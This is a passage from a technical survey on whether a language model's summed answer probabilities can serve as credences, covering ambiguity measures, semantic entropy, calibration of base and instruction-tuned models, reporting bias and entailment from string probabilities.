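Hou and colleagues try to measure how much of the spread in a model's answers comes from the question. Their method, input clarification ensembling, works as follows:

1. Have a language model write several clarifications of the question, such as "'This country' refers to the US."
2. Add each clarification to the question, sample ten answers, and group them by meaning.
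3. Average the resulting answer distributions over the clarifications.
4. Split the entropy of the average into two parts:

$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y; C \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_{C}\bigl[H(Y \mid x, C)\bigr].$$

Here $Y$ is the answer and $C$ is the clarification. The first term, the mutual information, measures how much the answers differ between clarifications, and Hou and colleagues use it to measure ambiguity. The second term is the average entropy that remains after clarification. For Clay Matthews, all 0.97 bits come from the first term. For the tallest building, assuming a single rival answer, the total of 0.72 bits splits into 0.11 for ambiguity and 0.61 for remaining doubt.

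They tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 200 AmbigQA questions and on a set of instructions, some of which they had deliberately made ambiguous. The table shows how well each score separated ambiguous items from clear ones, measured by AUROC.

| Score | AmbigQA | Instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Mutual information, clarifications written by a model | 0.717 | 0.813 |
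| Mutual information, clarifications from the dataset | 0.898 | 0.967 |

The large improvement in the last row suggests that finding the readings is the hardest part. The average in step 3 can differ from the distribution of the model's answers to the original question. For example, a model that always uses the same reading when it answers directly will still get several readings from the clarifications.

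Nahum and colleagues argue that ambiguity is better measured without using any answers. They prove that the mutual information equals the entropy of the readings if each reading has exactly one answer and no two readings share an answer, as with Clay Matthews. If every reading has the same distribution of answers, the mutual information is zero, however many readings there are. If two wordings of the same reading lead to different answers, the mutual information is positive even though the question isn't ambiguous.

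Their alternative groups the clarifications themselves by meaning and computes the entropy of those groups. Optionally, a model estimates how plausible each reading is. This matters for "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", where someone is more likely to mean the US bill than the Canadian or Australian one.

They tested this on three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three kinds of task: factual questions, questions about images and database queries. The method averaged an AUROC of 0.633 without using answers, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used them. On AmbigQA alone, the best versions of the two approaches were practically tied, at 0.670 and 0.667. Leaving out the answers saves a lot of computation, but at these scores neither approach detects ambiguity reliably.

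Tang and colleagues, by contrast, count readings that share an answer as one. Their method, CircleClar, collects possible answers from a model and has it write a clarification for each. The model then answers each clarified question several times. An answer passes if it is the most frequent reply to its own clarification and its share of the replies reaches a set threshold.

That share estimates $P(a \mid x, r)$, which can't be recovered from the mixture alone. But CircleClar writes only one clarification per answer, so it would test "Burj Khalifa" under just one of the two standards. This is fine for choosing a reply, which is the same under both, but the two readings have to stay separate when assigning credences. A clarification written to fit an answer might also give that answer away, which would inflate the share.

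### How uncertainty measures do on ambiguous questions

Ambiguity has only a weak effect on semantic entropy in practice, even though the Clay Matthews example suggests that it should raise entropy. Hou and colleagues' AUROC of 0.549 is barely better than chance. Staliūnaitė and colleagues got 0.54 on AmbigQA with Llama 3.1 8B, while classifiers trained on the model's internal state reached 0.71 to 0.73. So the internal state contained information about ambiguity that the spread of the model's answers mostly didn't reflect.

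Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Don't You Know?*. They used GPT-5 to write three versions of each question, and people then checked them. The first version had a single right answer. The second accepted any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third left out a detail needed to answer it. They then tested 16 uncertainty measures with five models on 539 questions of each kind.

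Their main metric, the prediction rejection ratio, shows how much the quality of the remaining answers improves when a system rejects the most uncertain ones first. It is 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect ranking. These are averages over the five models:

| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
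| String probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 measures did worse in both of the harder settings, but for different reasons. When a question has $N$ equally good answers, a model that has learned them all may give each a probability of $1/N$, so it looks uncertain even though every answer is right. Such a question can have diverse answers without being ambiguous, as "Name a desert animal" has many right answers but only one reading. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates open questions like this from ambiguous ones. It also separates ambiguity that is visible in the wording from ambiguity that takes knowledge to notice, such as knowing that there are two Clay Matthewses.

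On ambiguous questions, the models usually picked one reading and answered confidently, and they almost never asked for clarification. Their measured uncertainty was lower on these questions than on clear questions they answered wrongly. In the mixture, one reading has a probability close to 1, so the class probability is close to the conditional probability under that reading. The class probability may therefore be a reasonable credence in one proposition, but the asker may have meant a different one.

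Goloburda and colleagues' results don't test that possibility, because they counted a reply to an ambiguous question as right only if it asked for clarification. Semantic entropy's drop from 0.589 to 0.444 therefore shows that it often fails to flag incomplete questions, not that its class probabilities are wrong for the reading the model chose. The study didn't include models that reason before answering, which might notice missing details more often.

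Staliūnaitė and colleagues counted an answer as right if it matched any accepted reading. They tested six measures on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the measures predicted errors better on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. Giving the error predictor information about ambiguity improved the rejection ratio by more than 10 points for some measures. They also cite Tomov and colleagues (2025), who proved that measures based on agreement between answers are guaranteed to track a model's lack of knowledge only when the question itself creates no uncertainty. When Tomov and colleagues tested such measures on ambiguous questions, performance fell to nearly random.

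### Fixing the reading or averaging over readings

Averaging over readings can produce a credence, but in a different proposition. Suppose 60% of the people who ask about Clay Matthews mean Clay Matthews III. With no other information about the asker, 0.6 is a sensible credence that 91.5 is the number they want. That proposition is partly about the asker, so the weights must describe what people mean. A model's sampled answers may weight the readings differently, because they also depend on what the model knows and how its developers trained it.

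To get a credence in a claim about one player, one first has to specify which player the question is about. One can ask how many career sacks Clay Matthews III had, sample answers and add up their probabilities by meaning, then do the same for Clay Matthews Jr. In the example, "91.5" and "69.5" each get a probability of 1 for their own question. These probabilities no longer have to share a total of 1 because they come from separate distributions.

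The clarification has to leave only one answer, and that answer must also be valid for the original question. Tang and colleagues include both conditions in their definition. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?" has only one answer, but it isn't a clarification of the question about the snake. Since different wordings of the same clarification can affect a model's answers, it also makes sense to try several and see how much the probabilities change.

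If the person who asked is available, a system can ask which reading they meant instead of guessing how to weight the possible readings. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides 5,653 ambiguous questions for developing such systems, each with possible answers and a clarification question.

For time and place, Zhang and Choi add a phrase such as "as of 2017" or "in Tokyo" to the question. A date fixes which proposition the answer expresses, but the model may still answer from older information. If most of its training text about a country's presidency dates from before the last election, the former president's name can have a high class probability even when the question gives today's date.

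## Whether the summed probability matches how often the answer is right

Even when questions have only one reading, leading answers with a class probability of 0.70 may not be right 70% of the time. Testing whether the probabilities are calibrated takes many questions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a large scale in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* and proposed an explanation for why a model that only learns to predict text should be calibrated.

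They describe grouping by meaning as a collapsing function $B$, which takes a question and a response and returns one of a finite number of classes. For the question about Australia's capital, $B$ puts "Canberra." and "It's Canberra." in the same class. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its strings, and the largest class probability is the model's semantic confidence on that question. The model counts as right if its most probable class contains the reference answer.

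The theory allows $B$ to be any function, including one that sorts answers by first letter, and a model can be calibrated for one function but not another. But $B$ must always put the same answer in the same class, and the grouping of the River Murray answers doesn't guarantee this because it depends on the order of the answers.

### Why predicting text could calibrate meanings

The explanation starts from the loss that training minimizes, which is $-\log_2 p$ bits for a text to which the base model gave probability $p$. Suppose there are many questions on which the leading class has a probability of 0.70 but is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every string in the leading class by 6/7 and that of every other string by 4/3 lowers the leading class to 0.60 and raises the rest to 0.40, without changing the relative probabilities of the wordings within each class.

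In the 60% of cases where the leading class is right, the loss goes up by 0.222 bits. In the other 40% it goes down by 0.415 bits. The average change is 0.6 × 0.222 − 0.4 × 0.415 = −0.033 bits per question. An overconfident model could therefore predict text better by becoming less confident, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training should already have made such easy improvements.

The difficulty is that a model writes one token at a time, so it can't multiply the probabilities of complete strings. It has to adjust its next-token probabilities, starting with the first token. Let $g$ be the probability that the answer will end up in the leading class once the model has written a particular token. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the correction multiplies that token's probability by

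$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g,$$

after which the probabilities have to be rescaled to sum to 1. Here $e^{\tau}$ is the factor by which the odds of the leading class should change, which in the example is (0.6/0.4)/(0.7/0.3) = 0.64. With invented values of $g$, the first token changes as follows:

| First token | $g$ | Probability multiplied by, after rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Canberra" | 1.00 | 0.86 |
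| "The" | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| "Sydney" | 0.00 | 1.33 |

"The" keeps its probability because it leaves the chance of a Canberra answer at 0.70.

To make this correction, a model must estimate $g$ for each token and its confidence on the question as a whole, which determines $\tau$. Both estimates are predictions about its own later output, so it can make them without knowing the right answer. A model can probably predict before the first token how often it will say Canberra when asked for the capital of Australia, but it probably can't predict its answer to a long calculation whose result emerges only at the end. The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone.

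### What is proved and what is conjectured

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the leading class is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule that adjusts its probability based on the current value of that probability would reduce the expected loss. This holds for any model, any collapsing function and any distribution of questions and answers.

A more general version of the theorem, which covers imperfect calibration, implies that if confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average, some rule of this kind would save at least 0.029 bits per question. The guaranteed saving is proportional to the square of the error, so correcting a 2-point error may save as little as 0.001 bits per question, and training has little to gain from removing errors that small.

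The argument also assumes that training finds every improvement of this kind that is easy to learn. An earlier theorem about neural networks partly supports this assumption. Roughly, the lowest-loss network of a given size already captures any gain that a somewhat smaller network could have added. But training a language model may not find the lowest-loss network.

The last step in the argument is the claim that the correction is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers. The formula above proves only that the correction is easy to *represent*, because a small addition to the model could compute it from $g$. It doesn't show that training would find that addition.

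A model that is overconfident on trivia and equally underconfident on arithmetic could look calibrated on a mixture of the two. To be calibrated on each, it must also be able to tell them apart, which should be easy for collections as different as those in the experiments.

### Base models that answer directly

Two of the three links rest partly on conjecture, so the argument depends heavily on the tests. Nakkiran and colleagues tested up to 10,000 questions from each of four collections: GSM8K (school arithmetic), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, whose factual questions OpenAI chose because they were hard for its own models.

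Each prompt contained five example questions with answers, which led the model to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after writing out its reasoning. The researchers drew 50 responses per question at a temperature of 1. For short and reasoned answers to mathematics questions, software extracted the final result. In most other cases, Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reduced each response to a short answer, and on factual questions it also identified which answers were equivalent. The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families.

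Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated on all four collections, and it made little difference whether they answered in a phrase or a sentence. The example sentences deliberately varied in structure, so the models had many ways to word each answer. A single sentence could therefore have a low probability even when the answer was very likely to be right, but the total probability of its class still matched the accuracy. This is good evidence that summing the probabilities of different wordings gives a number that matches how often the answer is right, which the AUROC results for semantic entropy couldn't show.

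With 50 responses, an estimated class probability of 0.70 has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Noise like this makes a perfectly calibrated model look slightly miscalibrated, so it is unlikely to account for the good results.

Calibration error was unrelated to accuracy among these base models, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were generally well calibrated. A small model gets fewer questions right, but it also spreads its probability over more answers. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions with lettered options had found that calibration improved with size.

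### What further training does

Many of the models further trained as assistants were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. The theory covers only training that minimizes the log loss, so it doesn't directly predict this miscalibration, but it also gives no reason to expect calibration after other kinds of training.

Nakkiran and colleagues looked more closely at three models from one lineage. The first was the base model Mistral 7B. The second, a version of Zephyr, was trained further on example responses, with the same log loss as the base model. The third had that further training followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO doesn't reward a model for giving answers probabilities that match how often they are right. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other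 two were better calibrated.

This is expected if the change of loss caused the problem, but the evidence comes from a single lineage, and each stage also used different data. In their preprint, Nakkiran and colleagues blamed reinforcement learning for breaking calibration, but in the later conference abstract they blamed "instruction-tuning procedures" in general.

Results for lettered options indicate how large the damage can be. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. It also separates the effect of instruction tuning from that of the chat format, which marks the question as the user's message and the answer as the assistant's. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between probability and accuracy, in percentage points.

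| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format | Accuracy, base → chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 62.8% → 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 74.0% → 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 67.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 81.4% → 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 | 49.5% → 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 | 73.0% → 74.5% |

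The training added 13 points of calibration error on average, and the chat format added another 3. All six models also became more accurate, so a more accurate model can have less reliable probabilities. These figures are for the probabilities of answer letters, which don't vary in wording, so the figures for class probabilities could be different.

### Reasoning before the answer

Models also lost calibration on mathematics when they reasoned first, often in the opposite direction. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Suppose 60 out of 100 reasoned responses reach the right number, and the other 40 are scattered over many wrong ones. The right number is by far the most common answer, but its class probability is only 0.60. If most questions are like this, the most common answer is almost always right, but its average probability is far below 1. Assistant models that reasoned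 first were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the competition-level problems.

The same kinds of base model were calibrated when they answered mathematics questions immediately, so the subject doesn't explain the poor calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to how predictable the answers are. Reasoning helps because it leads to answers the model couldn't have produced immediately, which also makes them hard to predict from the question.

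Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, reach a more favourable conclusion about models of this kind. They had instruction-tuned and reasoning models write ten long answers to each scientific or mathematical question, and used the share that agreed on the final answer as the confidence. This measure was well calibrated, unlike the other three methods they compared, which were P(True), confidence stated in words, and claim-conditioned probability.

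Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues presented each option separately and had the model decide whether it was correct. They measured confidence as the share of responses that agreed on a yes/no verdict, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues used the share that agreed on one of many possible answers.

Müller and colleagues report calibration error and calibration plots, but they also summarize their results with the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be perfect even for a badly calibrated model. If answers with confidences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are right 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, the correlation is 1, but every confidence is 20 percentage points too high.

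Their separate test of letter probabilities suggests that the effect of further training depends on how a developer does it. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral did the same after reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities more spread out and were mostly calibrated as well as the base models or better. Müller and colleagues couldn't examine the training itself, so they offer this explanation only as a hypothesis. The models named in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, and because results differed between developers, newer models may not behave the same way.

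### Predicting calibration without an answer key

If calibration depends on whether a model can predict its own answers, one should be able to forecast it without knowing any right answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tried this on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models and all three answer styles:

1. Sample 50 responses to each question and reduce each one to its final answer.
2. Train a small add-on to the model, called a LoRA adapter, to give those final answers immediately. If the original responses included reasoning, the add-on has to skip it.
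3. On questions held back from training, measure how far the add-on's predictions are from the model's actual distribution of answers.

The measure in step 3 is the add-on's average log loss minus the model's semantic entropy, so a perfect prediction has a gap of zero. Suppose a model answers "12" 90% of the time and "15" 10% of the time, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.47 bits. If the add-on predicts 60% and 40%, its average loss is 0.80 bits and the gap is 0.33 bits.

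Models with small gaps were well calibrated, as the theory predicts. The large gaps and large calibration errors came from models that reasoned before answering, and from the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. So the correlation across these 15 cases mostly reflects the known difference between reasoning and answering directly. The smallest model is more informative because it was an exception to the good calibration of base models, and the add-on identified it without an answer key.

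### What calibration leaves open

A model can be calibrated over a whole set of questions but not over parts of it. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.70 on each of 1,000 questions, half about rivers and half about treaties, and is right on 90% of the river questions and 50% of the treaty questions. It is right on 70% overall, so it is calibrated over the whole set, but 0.70 is too low for the river questions and too high for the treaty questions. The theory suggests that training would remove this error, because a model can easily distinguish rivers from treaties. It gives less reason to expect calibration within groups of questions that the model can't distinguish.

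The test also covers only the leading class. Suppose the model always gives its first, second and third answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and they are right on 700, 50 and 250 of 1,000 questions. The model passes perfectly, even though its probability is far too high for the second answer and far too low for the third. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect calibration to hold for every class, because the correction would then depend on the whole list of class probabilities, and there are too many possible lists for a model to learn a separate adjustment for each. These results therefore offer little reassurance to someone who wants a credence in a rare but dangerous diagnosis.

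The theory doesn't cover every collection of questions. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions, because its questions aren't typical of the training text. Calibration on separate questions also doesn't guarantee that a model's probabilities for logically related claims are coherent.

### Mapping class probabilities to a posterior

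When class probabilities are miscalibrated, one can try to correct them using questions with known answers. *Semantic Calibration of LLMs Through the Lens of Temperature Scaling* recommends adjusting the temperature. But a single temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others.

Dixon, in a July 2026 preprint, aims to get the right probabilities in each case, a stricter goal than calibration on average. In the medical example, the strings that call for urgent action have a combined probability of 0.60. Suppose "routine follow-up" has 0.25, "insufficient information" 0.10 and everything else 0.05. Dixon treats these numbers as measurements that may need correcting to match a posterior, the probability of each state of the patient given the evidence. The posterior comes from a separate statistical model that doesn't involve the language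 model. A mapping from the measurements to the posterior might turn the 0.60 for urgent action into 0.51, with 0.48 for routine care and 0.01 for insufficient information.

To build the mapping, one first drops the unmatched strings and rescales the rest, which gives 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. One then fits a linear function between the logarithms of the ratios of these numbers and those of the posterior, using cases where the posterior is known. Dixon proves a bound on the error that enters before the mapping. Let $m_0$ be the least total probability that the declared meanings can have, and let $e$ be the probability of strings in the wrong group or missing from the list, plus any error in the computed probabilities. If $e < m_0$, the rescaled numbers differ from the correct ones by at most

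$$\frac{2e}{m_0}$$

in total. With $e = 0.03$, this is 0.075 if the declared meanings cover at least 0.80 of the probability, but 0.30 if they may cover only 0.20. Rescaling can thus turn a small grouping error into a large one when most of the model's answers fit none of the declared meanings.

Dixon tested the mapping on simulated cases with three possible states and exactly known posteriors, using two small OpenAI models. For each model, Dixon fitted the mapping on 240 cases and tested it on 100. The average error, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, was 0.039 for one model and 0.037 for the other. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and never exceeds 1. Error margins designed to cover 90% of new cases covered 94% for the first model and 90% for the second.

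The entropy of the model's probabilities had practically no correlation with the entropy of the true posterior before the mapping (−0.001), but a correlation of 0.74 afterwards. In this experiment, then, the spread of the model's raw probabilities was almost no guide to how much uncertainty remained given the evidence, although they contained information that the mapping could recover.

More than 98% of the remaining squared error persisted when Dixon repeated the measurements, so drawing more samples would hardly have reduced it. The estimates also depended on the prompt. The two models' estimates stayed within a preset margin in 94% and 100% of trials when the prompt was paraphrased, but in only 71% and 81% when the evidence came before the definitions of the states.

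The models in the simulated cases had to reply with one of three codes, so the experiment tested the mapping but not the grouping of free wordings. The method also needs an independent source of correct posteriors. A simulation provides them by design, and a well-tested diagnostic model might do so in medicine. For a question such as what the capital of Australia is, one can look up the right answer, but there is usually no agreed posterior for a mapping to reproduce.

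## How likely a model is to say something and how likely it is to be true

Suppose someone has counted every tokenization, grouped the answers by meaning, decided how to treat vague ones and asked a question with only one reading. The class probability of "Canberra" is still the probability that the model will *say* Canberra. To compare it with the probability that Canberra *is* the capital, one can split it up by what the fact might be. For a class of answers $c$ and possible facts $s$,

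$$P(c) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(c \mid s).$$

All of these probabilities are conditional on the question. $P(s)$ is the probability that $s$ is the fact, and $P(c \mid s)$ is the probability of an answer in class $c$ if $s$ is the fact. For an ideal base model, the factor $P(c \mid s)$ describes what the people who wrote the training text would say if the capital were Canberra, and what they would say if it were Sydney.

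Let $c_s$ be the class of answers that state $s$. Its probability has two parts:

$$P(c_s) = P(s)\,P(c_s \mid s) + \sum_{s' \neq s} P(s')\,P(c_s \mid s').$$

This sum equals $P(s)$ if writers always state the fact, so that $P(c_s \mid s) = 1$, and never make a false claim, so that the remaining terms are 0. Each fact then has exactly one class of reply. Both conditions are necessary for the equality to hold whatever the value of $P(s)$, and if either fails, the two numbers can agree only by coincidence. The equality requires $P(c_s \mid s) = 1$ when $s$ is certain, and $P(c_s \mid s') = 0$ when some other fact $s'$ is certain.

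The first condition fails in the following example. The probability that Canberra is the capital is 0.90, but writers hedge 30% of the time if the capital is Canberra and never if it is Sydney.

| Fact | Probability | Says Canberra | Says Sydney | Hedges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra is the capital | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Sydney is the capital | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Class probability | | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

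If we drop the hedges and rescale, Canberra gets 0.63/0.73 = 0.86, still short of 0.90. The odds fall from 9:1 to 6.3:1 because each fact's probability is multiplied by how often people report it, here 0.7 against 1. Rescaling would give exactly 0.90 if hedging were equally common in both cases.

The error here is just 0.04, but nobody can tell its size from the class probabilities alone. The same three totals would result if the probability that Canberra is the capital were 0.70 and writers hedged 10% of the time when it is and two-thirds of the time when Sydney is. Any probability for Canberra from 0.63 to 0.90 fits the totals. These are the lower and upper bounds one gets by treating a hedge as a vague answer, and they can fail if writers sometimes state falsehoods.

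### What people leave out

Much of what people know never gets written down because it is too obvious. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme question the common assumption, in work that extracts knowledge from text, that people write about actions, outcomes and properties roughly as often as they occur. They call the difference between how often something is written about and how often it occurs reporting bias.

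Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention the colour of a yellow one. To use invented numbers, suppose 90% of bananas are yellow and 10% are green, and that writers mention the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and 30% of the green ones. Writers then describe 0.9% of all bananas as yellow and 3% as green, so about 77% of the bananas with a stated colour are green.

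The problem is older than large language models. Lecture slides by Rudinger (2017) describe KNEXT, a system that collected general knowledge from text. It found 107 statements that the earth revolves around the sun and 50 that the sun revolves around the earth. If we treated each claim's share of these statements as its probability, the first would get 0.68 and the second 0.32. The true claim is the more frequent one here, but 0.32 is too high a credence in the false one.

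Asking a direct question probably reduces reporting bias, since someone who answers "What colour is a ripe banana?" has to name a colour. But it doesn't make every proposition equally likely to be an answer, because people prefer informative claims. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, give the example of someone who has just said "I have two cats." The speaker is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts the first sentence, or with "I have a cat", which adds nothing to it. "One is orange" is much more natural. A listener who trusts the speaker should have a credence close to 1 in "I have a cat" and close to 0 in its negation, although the speaker is unlikely to say either.

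Negations and disjunctions are rare answers for the same reason. If ten cities could be the capital, there are $2^{10}$ = 1,024 propositions of the form "The capital is one of these cities", counting those for the empty set and the full set. A speaker who knows the answer names one city, and only ten of the propositions are of that kind. Almost all the others, such as "It's Perth or Hobart" and "It isn't Melbourne", have practically no class probability, whatever credence they deserve.

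### The message and its form

Linguists face a related problem when they use string probabilities to study grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, write the probability of a string $y$ as

$$P(y) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(y \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m),$$

where $m$ is the message that the writer wants to express and $g$ records whether the writer expresses it grammatically. $P(m)$ is the probability that someone will want to express the message, which is different from the probability that the message is true. "He went to the store" should be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store" because people write about some unnamed man far more often than about anyone called Cordelia.

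An ungrammatical string can be more probable than a grammatical one if its message is more likely. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", since people rarely write about several moons. Isolating grammar requires comparing two strings with the same message. The probability of the message, $P(m)$, is then roughly the same for both and cancels out of their ratio, leaving the probability of the error.

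Hu and colleagues tested this account on about 280,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical, in English and Chinese. As they predicted, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, and the correlation generally weakened as the sentences differed more in meaning. GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of the English pairs. When Hu and colleagues pooled all the sentences, no probability-based score separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones with an AUROC above 0.75.

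The same comparison doesn't work for truth. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" have the same form but different messages, so the probabilities of expressing those messages don't cancel in the ratio of the string probabilities. That ratio reflects how often people want to make each claim. Someone correcting a common mistake or setting a trick question might mention Sydney without doubting that Canberra is the capital.

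### Reporting an outcome and guessing it

What people say also depends on whether they know the outcome. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time:

| Who is writing | Probability of writing "heads" |
| --- | --- |
| Someone who saw the toss and always reports it | 0.60 |
| Someone who saw the toss but mentions heads more readily than tails | above 0.60 |
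| Someone who didn't see the toss and wants to guess right | 1 |

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a person who always guesses heads is right 60% of the time. Guessing heads 60% of the time and tails 40% would match the coin's behaviour better but would be right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. The second row also applies to language models, which tend to write "heads" even when the prompt describes a fair coin.

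Wagner and Abend distinguish three goals behind these numbers. In distribution estimation, a model should reproduce the frequencies in its training text. In response prediction, it should give the best reply, so all the probability should go to one answer. In target distribution estimation, it should estimate the probabilities of events in the world, which may differ from the frequencies in the text. They show that the two match if the writer saw the outcome and always reports it faithfully, which is the condition derived above. Of the common ways to use a model, they think only having it state a probability in words, such as "60%", is aimed at event probabilities.

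Wagner and Abend conclude that one shouldn't interpret the probability that a model generates an answer as its confidence in that answer. A model that aims for accuracy and has a credence of 0.6 in an answer has no reason to give a different one 40% of the time. They therefore find it unsurprising that models look badly calibrated after further training as assistants.

This is convincing for assistants, but it doesn't rule out the confidence reading for base models. A base model predicts what somebody else wrote. If that person knew the answer and the model doesn't, the best the model can do is spread its probability according to its own uncertainty about the fact. This would explain why the class probabilities of base models that answer directly usually match their accuracy.

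But if the writers disagree, a base model should reproduce the disagreement. Wagner and Abend use the question "Is Earth flat or round?" and base the shares of answers on a survey of American adults: 80% round, 10% flat and 10% unsure. A model that imitated this population would say that the earth is flat in about one conversation in ten. In the formula, $P(\text{round})$ can be 1 while $P(\text{says flat} \mid \text{round})$ is 0.10. The class probability of "flat" is then the share of people who say so, and the model can produce it without doubting that the earth is round.

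### Recovering entailment from what people say

Text can nevertheless carry precise information about meaning. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that under certain assumptions one can tell whether one sentence entails another from the probabilities of texts alone. They average over what speakers believe:

$$p(z) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\bigl[p(z \mid w)\bigr],$$

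where $z$ is a text and $w$ is a speaker's complete set of beliefs. A speaker can be wrong about the world as long as the speaker is sincere.

The simplest version assumes that speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Then $x$ entails $y$ exactly when $p(xy) = p(xx)$, that is, when speakers are as likely to say $x$ followed by $y$ as to say $x$ twice. For example, suppose speakers are equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two cats, and can say "I have a cat", say "I have two cats" or stop. Someone with two cats chooses each option with probability 1/3. Someone with one cat says "I have a cat" or stops, with probability 1/2 each, and someone with no cats always stops.

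| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I have two cats" | "I have a cat" | 0.037 |
| "I have two cats" | "I have two cats" | 0.037 |
| "I have a cat" | "I have two cats" | 0.037 |
| "I have a cat" | "I have a cat" | 0.120 |

The first two rows are equal because anyone who can truthfully say "I have two cats" can also say "I have a cat". The last two differ because people with only one cat can repeat "I have a cat" but can't truthfully go on to say "I have two cats". So having two cats entails having a cat, but not the other way round.

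Although these speakers are completely truthful, the probability that one of them says a sentence is far from the probability that it is true. Two-thirds of them have a cat, but the chance that a speaker begins with "I have a cat" is only 0.28. We can work out from these probabilities how the two claims are related, but they don't directly give us a credence in either.

Real people don't pick true sentences at random. The main theorem therefore assumes speakers who follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation and balance information against effort. After saying $x$, such a speaker says $y$ with probability proportional to

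$$\exp\bigl(\alpha\, I(y \mid x; w) - c(y)\bigr),$$

where $I$ is the information that $y$ adds for the listener, $c$ is the cost of saying it, and $\alpha > 0$ sets how much information matters. The test for entailment becomes

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)},$$

with $\$$ standing for the end of the text. If $x$ entails $y$, then $y$ adds no information after $x$, and neither does stopping. The odds of saying $y$ instead of stopping depend only on the cost of each, which makes the left side $e^{c(\$) - c(y)}$. Repeating $y$ after itself adds no information either, so the right side has the same value.

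The proof assumes that the listener takes in everything the first time, so that repetition is never useful, and that the model assigns every text its exact probability. Estimating the probabilities of four-word sentences by counting would take about $10^{10}$ sentences, roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3, and ten-word sentences would take about $10^{17}$. A language model can estimate the probability of texts it has never seen, but training does little to make those estimates accurate for the same sentence twice in a row, which hardly ever occurs. An erratum adds that the test can give a false positive for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other.

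The 2024 paper tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 70B, using standard collections of sentence pairs labelled for entailment. The score was the logarithm of the left side minus the logarithm of the right. It detected entailment well above chance on the broad collections, and better models generally did better. But scores were higher when the first sentence entailed the second, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts, since cooperative speakers should avoid sentences that add nothing. Scores on some artificial examples, such as those built around "and" and "or", did follow the theory.

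To find out why, Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other text for sentences entailed by the five sentences before them. These made up between 0.24% and 1.88% of the sentences, depending on the source. By their rough calculation, the theory allows at most about 0.001%. About 44% of the examples were repetitions and 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as when a restaurant reviewer complains about the oysters at length and ends by saying he was disappointed in them.

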